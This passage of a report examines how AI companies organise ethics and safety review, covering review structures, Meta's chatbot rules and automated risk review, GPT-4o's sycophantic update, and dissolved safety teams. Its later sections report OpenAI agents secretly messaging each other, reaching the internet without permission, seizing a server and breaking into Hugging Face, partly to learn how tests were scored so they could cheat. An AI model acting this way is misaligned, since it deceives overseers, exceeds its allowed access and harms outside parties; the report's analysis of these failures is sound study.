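| One review that managers usually act on | 600 | 420 | 378 |

The three independent reviews find over 50 per cent more problems than the single review, but managers act on only half of their reports, so the company fixes about 33 per cent of all problems, compared with 38 per cent under the single review. Managers would have to act on about 58 per cent of the three reviews' reports to match the single review. If they acted on 90 per cent, the company would fix about 59 per cent of all problems, so independent reviews are well worth having when managers act on them.

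The result also depends on how the findings reach managers. The table assumes the company pools them, so each problem has one chance of being reported. If the three independent reviews reported separately, a problem that two of them found would have two chances. Managers would then hear about roughly 80 per cent of all problems and fix 40 per cent, slightly more than with the single review. Separate routes to senior managers can therefore make up for some lack of authority.

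Real reviews probably fall between the two extremes. They miss some of the same harms if they use the same list of harms, or if the committee reads only what the other two have written. The mood-tracking chatbot could pass all three because the form has no question about dependence, the red team tests it for only a few weeks, and the committee sees a summary of both. No report would then mention dependence, so even managers who act on every report would do nothing about it.

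A company can make its reviews less alike by using reviewers with different backgrounds, information and employers. OpenAI applies a similar idea to its software by training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its monitoring programs, so that the two are less likely to fail together. With Astra, the four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found some that got the model to help with hacking. It is unclear from the card whether those would have met the same criteria. OpenAI's staff also had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

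## Can product teams review their own work?

Product teams can review their own work fairly well for risks that someone has already described to them, and they can fix those risks earlier and more cheaply than an outside reviewer could. They are much less reliable when no review form mentions the risk, or when users like the feature that causes it.

Companies have product teams review their own work in three ways. Some embed reviewers or volunteer "champions" in the teams. Others add ethics questions to a privacy or legal review that the teams already have to complete. A newer method is automated risk review, in which a team answers questions about its product and software uses the answers to determine what the team must do before launch.

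### Champions

"Champion" is a role title in Microsoft's main business groups, but *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for people who push for responsible AI (RAI) on their own initiative. Someone with the title may get training and working hours for the job, while a volunteer has only the time she can spare.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes the daily work of people who have worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. The researchers interviewed 17 people for about an hour each and held five workshops, which brought the total to 23 people from 17 companies. Many had gone beyond their job descriptions to do this work.

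Much of the work was translating between data scientists, who tended to judge a model by its outputs, and designers and product managers, who thought about what users would complain about. One product manager turned regular staff meetings into joint sessions where engineers and product staff reviewed the model's errors and agreed on a fairness requirement for each step of building it. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained statistical measures of fairness through real situations. A central ethics team would find this hard to do for every product, because it depends on knowing the product and the people well.

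Managers often didn't notice the work. Most of the organisations did not count it in annual evaluations, and colleagues expected one workshop to be enough. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy wrote an introduction to AI fairness in her spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees. She was frustrated that others avoided responsibility for fairness, but as a woman of colour she felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. The study recruited people who were already doing this work, so it provides little evidence about how product teams manage without them.

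### Fairness questions on a privacy form

One data scientist in the study had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company had repeatedly refused to adopt them. Its privacy team already had a ten-question form that every product team had to complete before launching an AI feature. The data scientist and a teammate persuaded the privacy team to add some questions about fairness, a tactic Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". Product teams didn't need to be persuaded to answer them, because the form was mandatory. The tactic also led people from other teams to get in touch and say they wanted to work on fairness too.

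Four of the participants described using privacy procedures like this. One, a product manager, said she or he would "always start by adding little things" to privacy practice, since nobody at the company needed convincing that privacy was important. The manager and the data scientist both hoped to have a separate fairness review eventually. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more resources from senior leaders.

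Privacy and fairness can also conflict. A company has to know or estimate its users' race to check whether a product works equally well for each racial group, but a privacy reviewer will usually want it to hold as little of that information as possible. Adding a few fairness questions to the end of a privacy form doesn't make anyone responsible for resolving this conflict.

Some participants also appealed to engineers' liking for numbers. One company scored models from 1 to 10, and a model with no analysis of fairness got a low score. The product manager explained that engineers "just don't like low scores". Others who used such figures admitted that the figures left out much of what fairness means to the people affected. A score also gives engineers a target they can reach without solving the problem.

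### Deciding what to build

The best argument for review inside product teams is that they hear about plans first, when a product can still be dropped with almost no loss. Once a company has trained and released a model, fixing an ethical problem is often impractical, according to research cited in *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025).

Jung and colleagues tested whether ordinary product staff would raise ethical objections at that early stage. They recruited 15 designers, engineers, data scientists, managers and business strategists with at least two years' experience of developing new AI products, without telling them that the study was about ethics. The participants formed four teams and played colleagues at a fictional education company. In a 90-minute online workshop, they considered six ideas for AI products. Each person first rated the ideas alone, using 15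 questions about matters such as value to users, revenue, cost, errors and possible harm. The team then discussed each idea and placed it on a chart of risk against benefit.

All four teams rejected the same two ideas as high in risk and low in benefit. One would have graded teachers, partly using classroom cameras, so that school districts could decide whom to lay off. The other would have monitored students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams mostly favoured a careers adviser and a programming tutor.

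Participants thought the teacher-grading system might be quite valuable to school administrators, who would be the customers, but decided that the harm to teachers, who would neither buy nor use it, mattered more. When discussing the exam monitor, they pointed out that nervousness looks different in different cultures and that a false accusation could ruin a student's relationship with the school. They also thought that both systems would be expensive and work badly. So although the ethical objections were sometimes central to the discussion, it is hard to tell whether they would have led participants to reject a cheap and accurate system.

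Reviewing ideas in the workshop was also much easier than reviewing a real product. No participant had spent a year building the teacher-grading system or had a bonus that depended on it. The rating sheet included explicit questions about bias, misuse, harm to users and harm to society, which an ordinary planning meeting may not cover. The teams compared several ideas at once, whereas a team reviewing its own product usually has just one design. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rate a design more highly, and criticise it less readily, when they see it on its own.

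Most participants said that in their actual jobs they helped improve existing products but had no part in choosing new ones. The few who did help choose said that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious ideas that followed market trends. An embedded reviewer may therefore attend a project's first meeting after more senior people have already made the most important decision.

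### "No responsible AI concerns"

The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed behaved very differently from the workshop participants. The researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. They also interviewed two members of its governance team, which promoted responsible AI, and three data scientists from different projects.

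The governance team had written templates, run training and coached people individually. Even so, in the project meetings it was invited to, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk assessment templates only if she had to. Another team completed them after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

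Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Staff had heard a lot about racist and sexist algorithms, so they assumed that a project with no obvious connection to race or gender was fine. That would lead them to overlook privacy, safety and harm to other groups. This is plausible, but the researchers present it as a guess. They also studied only one organisation, could not record the meetings, and would have missed informal conversations.

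The researchers then tried to change such attitudes with invented stories of harm. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. An AI system wrote similarly surprising and severe stories about each participant's own project. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who saw plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories.

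So indifference isn't fixed, and a company might reduce it with fairly little effort. But staff who spend longer on an exercise in front of researchers may not go on to change a product. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that lasting changes in attitude would take years to observe. Unusual stories may also lose their effect once staff have read many of them.

The participants' different situations may explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Jung and colleagues' participants had to answer questions about harm and had no stake in the ideas, whereas Nahar and colleagues' data scientists had clients, deadlines and a template they could ignore. Product staff seem able to recognise many ethical problems when they are required to consider them, but a company can't assume that they will do so unprompted. The governance team's failure should also concern supporters of central teams, because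 the team had expertise and enthusiasm but still got little more than box-ticking.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

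A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in detail how the update had got through the company's checks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The table summarises OpenAI's account.

| Check before release | What it covered | What staff learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
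| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

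OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release checks. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of those checks. Staff therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease. They launched the update because of the response from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a particularly poor guide here. During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The trial then counted the same sort of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well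 in it.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the hands-on testers. An article reposted as ISPR's *Perils of presence* made much the same criticism. Both draw on OpenAI's account, so neither independently confirms it. According to that account, some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

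Still, the people closest to the product did notice that something was wrong. They lost the argument because they had only an impression, while the case for launching rested on measurements. An ethics team responsible for emotional reliance might have turned that impression into a test, such as giving the model a bad plan and counting how often it approved. The team might equally have lost the argument, as Google's reviewers did over Bard.

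The product side was much better at repairing the damage. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that the update wasn't working as intended, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can't always fix a problem so quickly, though, and some users may have acted on the model's advice over the weekend.

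OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement, even if user trials looked good. That would put more of the burden of proof on the staff who want to release a model. OpenAI's later tests of Astra did cover emotional reliance, but adding tests is easier than delaying a popular update because a few experienced people dislike talking to it.

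### Meta's rules for its chatbots

GPT-4o's testers had no rule they could cite, whereas Meta had a rulebook of more than 200 pages, and some of its rules were terrible. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It listed as acceptable a reply admiring an eight-year-old's body. The rules also let the chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false stories about public figures if the stories carried a disclaimer.

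Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the company's rules for AI chatbots, according to the document containing them. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, reports that Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He also said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned.

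Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the report, described the standards as a working document that staff and contractors used in training the models. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), he said Meta's position was that senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise the passages about children. But the passages were more than loose wording, because the document listed example requests, acceptable replies and the reasons for accepting them.

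Nobody outside Meta knows what each approver read. With such a long document, the lawyers may have checked for legal liability, the engineers for whether contractors could apply the rules, and the policy staff for consistency with other policies. Each group could have assumed that another had considered whether the examples were decent. Several people may also have read the passages and accepted them. Adding another approver would do little to correct inattention in the first case or poor judgement in the second.

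The Meta case is evidence against relying on distributed sign-off, and nearly as strong evidence against relying on a named ethicist. Three departments approved rules that the company disowned as soon as a reporter asked about them, and the document records that Meta's chief ethicist approved them too. A chief ethicist who reviews a finished document along with everyone else may have no staff to test the examples on parents or child psychologists, and little power to send the document back. The ethicist's approval can even make matters worse, because colleagues may take it as a sign that an expert has dealt with their doubts.

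Meta had closed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, but it is unclear whether the team, which reportedly had little autonomy, would have stopped these rules. A standing team could have offered people with the time to read 200 pages and the duty to ask about each example. The stakes justified that work. In a survey cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office to Meta, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used AI companion chatbots.

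### Automated risk review at Meta

Bad rules matter more when a company uses software to apply them. In 2025, Meta began to automate much of its product review, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR. According to internal documents they had seen, automation would soon cover up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. The table shows what they found.

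| | Earlier review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| What a product team does | Submits the product to human reviewers | Fills in a questionnaire about it |
| What it gets back | The reviewers' questions and decision | In most cases, an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements |
| When it can launch | After the reviewers approve | After the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements |
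| When people review it | By default | When the project involves new risks or the team wants more advice |

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", would keep using human experts for new and complex issues, and was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and misinformation. Meta's Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.

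Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking and missed significant risks. Krieger used to lead the kind of work that Meta was cutting back, so he isn't neutral, but his point about incentives matches what ethics staff at other companies have told researchers. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more of it, with people checking the results.

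Meta disputed NPR's account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance and the system applies them, for example by giving a new product a standard set of requirements for deleting data. Anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions.

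Sherman and NPR may be describing the same system, since people can write every rule without anyone looking at a particular product. It then matters how the system identifies products that need human review. It can send a product to an expert if the team reports something unusual, but a team that hasn't noticed a risk won't report it. The data scientist who saw no responsible AI concerns would presumably have reported none on a questionnaire.

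Such a system would probably do well at reviewing how the chatbot that remembers its users' moods handles health data. It could classify a diagnosis as sensitive and immediately tell the team how long to keep it, perhaps more consistently than a tired human reviewer. It would flag the risk of lonely users coming to depend on the chatbot only if somebody had already written that risk into the rules. If the rules were wrong, as Meta's were about children, the system would apply the mistake to every product. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, likewise argued in September 2025 that AI could not overcome the flaws in Meta's policies.

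Meta's best argument is the number of reviews. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company carries out tens of thousands a year, and that experts used to spend hours just collecting information and completing forms. In a hypothetical case where Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and its experts have 100,000 hours for them, each review gets five hours. If software handles 90 per cent, the experts have 50 hours for each of the remaining 2,000. That would give them time to interview users or build a prototype test, which nobody can do in five hours.

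If the software wrongly treats 1 per cent of its 18,000 cases as routine, 180 products with serious problems will launch without an expert seeing them. Auditors who checked one automated decision in 20 would look at 900 cases and find about nine of the 180, assuming they recognised every one. That would be enough to estimate how often the system fails, but the other 171 or so products would still be in use.

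Meta used some of the time it saved to cut jobs rather than review harder cases. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 and quotes a memo in which Protti wrote that "we don't need as many roles". The cut was small compared with the 3,000 people who work mainly on privacy, according to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*. The reviewers' authority may matter more than their numbers. According to EMARKETER, The Information reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might lose their say over delaying launches, but it is unclear whether they did.

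By March 2026, Meta had turned its privacy review into a company-wide programme "with AI at its core". Protti says the system fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. If the system works, it gives product teams some of the early warning that an embedded reviewer would. In most cases, AI makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and important problems. Protti describes manual work as "the fallback — not the default", but does not say whether experts check every decision or only a sample.

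Protti writes that the programme produces "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no error rates and no example of a harm it prevented. Meta has disclosed more about its moderation of users' posts, a separate job that it has also been handing to AI. In November 2026, employees complained that the moderation systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations.

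A similar comparison would be harder for risk review, because a reviewer has to predict what a product will do, whereas a moderator can read the post. But Meta says it audits its automated decisions, so it should know how often the auditors disagree with them. It could also have both the software and human experts review a sample of past products, and see which identified the problems that emerged after launch.

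## What happened after dedicated teams were broken up?

Serious problems followed some of the breakups, but nobody has shown that the breakups caused them. Facebook dissolved its election team about five weeks before the attack on the US Capitol. Hate speech on Twitter rose around the time the company cut its ethics and moderation staff. OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in the same month that OpenAI reorganised its safety teams. In each case other things changed too, and at OpenAI the main warnings came before the reorganisation.

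To blame a breakup for later harm, we would have to rule out those other changes as the cause. We would also need reason to think the old team would have done something its successors didn't.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team worked on election interference, political misinformation and incitement to violence. In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company dissolved it and moved its members to other teams. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress confirming his defeat. Many people had used Facebook groups to spread the false claim that the election was stolen, under the slogan "Stop the Steal".

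Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to journalists and the US securities regulator. In October 2021, she told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Facebook, as she understood it, had explained breaking up the team by saying that the election had passed without riots and the team was no longer needed. She said this was when she stopped trusting the company to spend what was needed for safety.

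Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that the company had not disbanded the team but had merged it into a larger central one, so that methods invented for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. Microsoft and Meta later defended breaking up their AI ethics teams in much the same way.

The internal documents support part of Haugen's criticism. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published one of them, an analysis by Facebook staff of how the Stop the Steal movement had grown. The staff found that the company had judged groups and posts one at a time and had no good policy for a harmful movement whose members mostly broke no rule individually. A small number of people did much of the recruiting, with 0.3 per cent of those who sent invitations sending 30 per cent of the total.

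But this weakness existed before the breakup. The first large Stop the Steal group gained more than 300,000 members, and Facebook removed it by 5 November, while the civic integrity team still existed. Smaller groups then took its place.

A second set of documents concerns emergency measures that Facebook had prepared for the election, such as showing people fewer posts likely to incite violence. The company relaxed some of these measures after the vote and brought several back on 6 January, after the riot had begun. Facebook said it had adjusted them based on activity on the platform and information from the police, and had kept the ones it needed in place until February. It also said that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible for the violence.

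Facebook relaxed its precautions and dissolved the team at around the same time, while President Trump was telling his supporters that he had won the 2020 election, which he had lost. The breakup could have mattered if the team would otherwise have persuaded executives to keep the precautions. Haugen knew what managers had told her team, but she was not among the executives who made the decision, so we can't tell from her account whether the team would have persuaded them.

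The timing looks poor even if Facebook's account is accurate. Biden would not take office until 20 January, and the people who knew most about political violence on the platform were getting new managers and tasks. They still worked for the company, but they no longer had a single leader who could take an urgent warning to executives.

### Hate speech on Twitter

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2025) examined English-language posts on Twitter, now called X, from the beginning of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after Elon Musk bought the company than in the months before, and the increase lasted until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all became more common. Likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests more people were seeing or approving of them.

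Twitter had far fewer people to deal with such posts by then. It laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees in early November 2022 and closed its META ethics team at around the same time. Figures that X later gave Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, show that by the end of May 2023 its trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 per cent worldwide, and the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen by 80 per cent.

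Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any particular policy. It began just before Musk completed the purchase, so it started before the layoffs. Some of the early rise also came from a deliberate campaign. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said that about 300 accounts had produced more than 50,000 posts repeating a single slur in the first days after the takeover.

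Musk changed Twitter's rules as well as its staff. Twitter restored many accounts that its previous managers had suspended, began selling the badges that had marked verified users, and stopped enforcing its policy on Covid misinformation. Restored accounts could have increased hate speech even if every moderator had kept their job. Users may also have posted more hate speech because they expected Musk to tolerate it.

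Suppose hateful posts rose from 100 per million before the purchase to 150 per million afterwards. The loss of moderators might explain 40 of the extra 50, or only five, and the total would be the same. To separate the causes, researchers would need something like a list of the languages in which Twitter cut moderators first. They could then check whether hate speech rose sooner in those languages.

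Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third. Views can fall even as hateful posts increase if a platform leaves the posts up but shows them to fewer people. But likes doubled, which makes his claim doubtful for the whole period, though it could have been true of the few weeks he was talking about.

The study is also better evidence about moderators than about the ethics team. META's staff studied how Twitter's algorithms treated different groups of people, as in the image-cropping research, and weren't responsible for removing hateful posts. Hickey and colleagues didn't measure bias in the algorithms, where we would expect to find any damage from closing the team. For example, a recommendation system could favour one group's posts with nobody checking it.

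### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed three safety or policy teams between May 2024 and February 2026. Each time, it moved some or all of the team's work to other teams.

| Team | Its task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | Closed in May 2024, when its two leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were prepared for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader left |
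| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that such AI should benefit all of humanity | Closed by February 2026; its seven members moved to other teams |

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

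Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described as thinking about policies for both OpenAI and society at large. When he left, Brundage wrote that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for human-level AI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* notes that he mentioned his team's closure in the same announcement.

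OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, put Joshua Achiam in charge of it. After closing the team, OpenAI gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure probably had little direct effect on how OpenAI tested its models.

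OpenAI still had about 200 safety staff, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee and testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that he listed separate groups for guardrails and testing, severe risks, training models to follow human values, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. It is unclear from this how much of that research had stopped, or how many of the 200 were still working on it.

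People who inherited the work often left as well. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment research after Leike, went to Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left that November. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, stayed until July 2026, and Achiam had also left by mid-August. A company can truthfully say that each team's work has a new owner and still lose much of what the previous owners knew if the new ones leave too.

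### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a head of research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

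Heidecke was leaving after two years leading safety systems, where his work included testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August, less than a year after joining. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) describes her departure as one of several prominent exits amid growing concern about safety. The timing alone doesn't show why she left. Someone who stays less than a year has little time to learn how decisions are made or to follow a product from first idea to launch.

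### What happened to the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly described the change as streamlining.

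OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety".

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own article and apologised, saying it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin published OpenAI's denial above her original article, which she left unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

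The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest:

- Senior staff lead the work on particular risks.
- The work continues.
- Neither account names a new overall head of Preparedness below Jain.

They disagree about whether those people still form a team. If the subject leaders share staff, agree on methods and write their findings together, OpenAI's description is fair even without a separate head. If each works inside a different group and they meet only through Jain, they are a team mostly in name, and the arrangement is closer to distributed review. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify which is true.

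Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. That may be an overstatement, since all the subject leaders report to Jain. But she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so she will have less time than a full-time head of Preparedness to notice, for example, when one leader's test results change what another leader should look for.

### The order of events in 2026

The Financial Times report appeared about a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some coverage connected the two. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* dated the decision to just days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The table shows the incident alongside the changes to OpenAI's safety staff, with details of the incident taken from the company's technical report.

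| Date in 2026 | Tests and break-in | OpenAI's safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| By February | | Mission Alignment closes |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a file | |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace suspicious activity to a security test and advise that it can continue | |
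| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing | |
| 10 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online | Wired reports that safety and research are merging and Heidecke is leaving |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to Hugging Face and announces it | |
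| End of July | | The reported end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies |
| August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | News of Bakalar's departure |

The break-in ended on 13 July, so whatever happened to the Preparedness team at the end of July can't have caused it. The merger probably didn't cause it either. Planning for the merger may have distracted managers in the weeks before the announcement, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this, and staff had already missed the warnings in late May and June.

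The 2024 closures came before the incident. Superalignment had studied how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, and its members might have recognised what the agents' messages meant. But they might also have been working on something else that week, and other teams had taken over some of their research. No one can test whether keeping the team would have made a difference.

OpenAI and the Financial Times both say the Preparedness team still existed in May and June, and OpenAI's head of safety systems had been in the job for about two years. The incident is therefore better evidence that dedicated safety teams can fail to prevent such an incident than that closing them does harm. OpenAI ran the tests as part of its safety work, to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they needed.

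### How the warnings got lost

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The most useful detail for judging internal review is who had each piece of information.

In late May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages. This was the most important part of the problem, because the agents were supposed to work alone. In June, a security monitoring tool led on-call staff to a shared server that agents were using to exchange messages, but the staff let the test continue.

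A week later, that server failed. Investigators found signs that someone had taken control of it, so they rebuilt it, removed the exposed passwords and told the software's maker about a flaw. They treated the failure mainly as a security problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet know that the agents had a message board, or understand why it mattered. Rebuilding the server erased the board, but testing resumed on 7 July and agents created another the next day.

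OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it passed on and answered early warnings contributed to the incident. It says some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had dedicated safety teams, but nobody put these clues together. One reason, the technical report suggests, is that behaviour of this kind does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security engineer who sees an intruder on a server repairs the server, while someone who studies misbehaving models might instead ask why the agents sought access and whether they would try again after the repair.

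OpenAI's repairs deal with this partly by making responsibilities clearer. It is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, how serious each kind is, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also building tools that let staff shut down all tests of one kind at once. The company says its safety committees reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

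OpenAI also says that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation, and an attack is much easier to detect once you have studied it. An alert also does little good unless somebody acts on it, and when a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June, they let the test continue.

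### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

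METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and wanted to find out how the test scored them so that they could cheat. Some carried on even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

METR didn't investigate OpenAI's internal review. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but says almost all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Its investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before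 publication, and checking the report's claims was not part of their job.

So OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June, and for who decided to continue. Its account is more believable because it admits embarrassing mistakes. But a company can admit that staff missed a warning without revealing whether someone asked to stop the tests and a manager refused. A missed warning would call for better ways of passing on information, while a refused request would call for reviewers with more authority.

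OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any cases it marks in the text. It also admits that it considered whether its wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although it stands by its findings. Independent investigators who need a company's permission for access will often have this problem.

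### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was therefore well placed to see how much time the company allowed for safety work before a launch.

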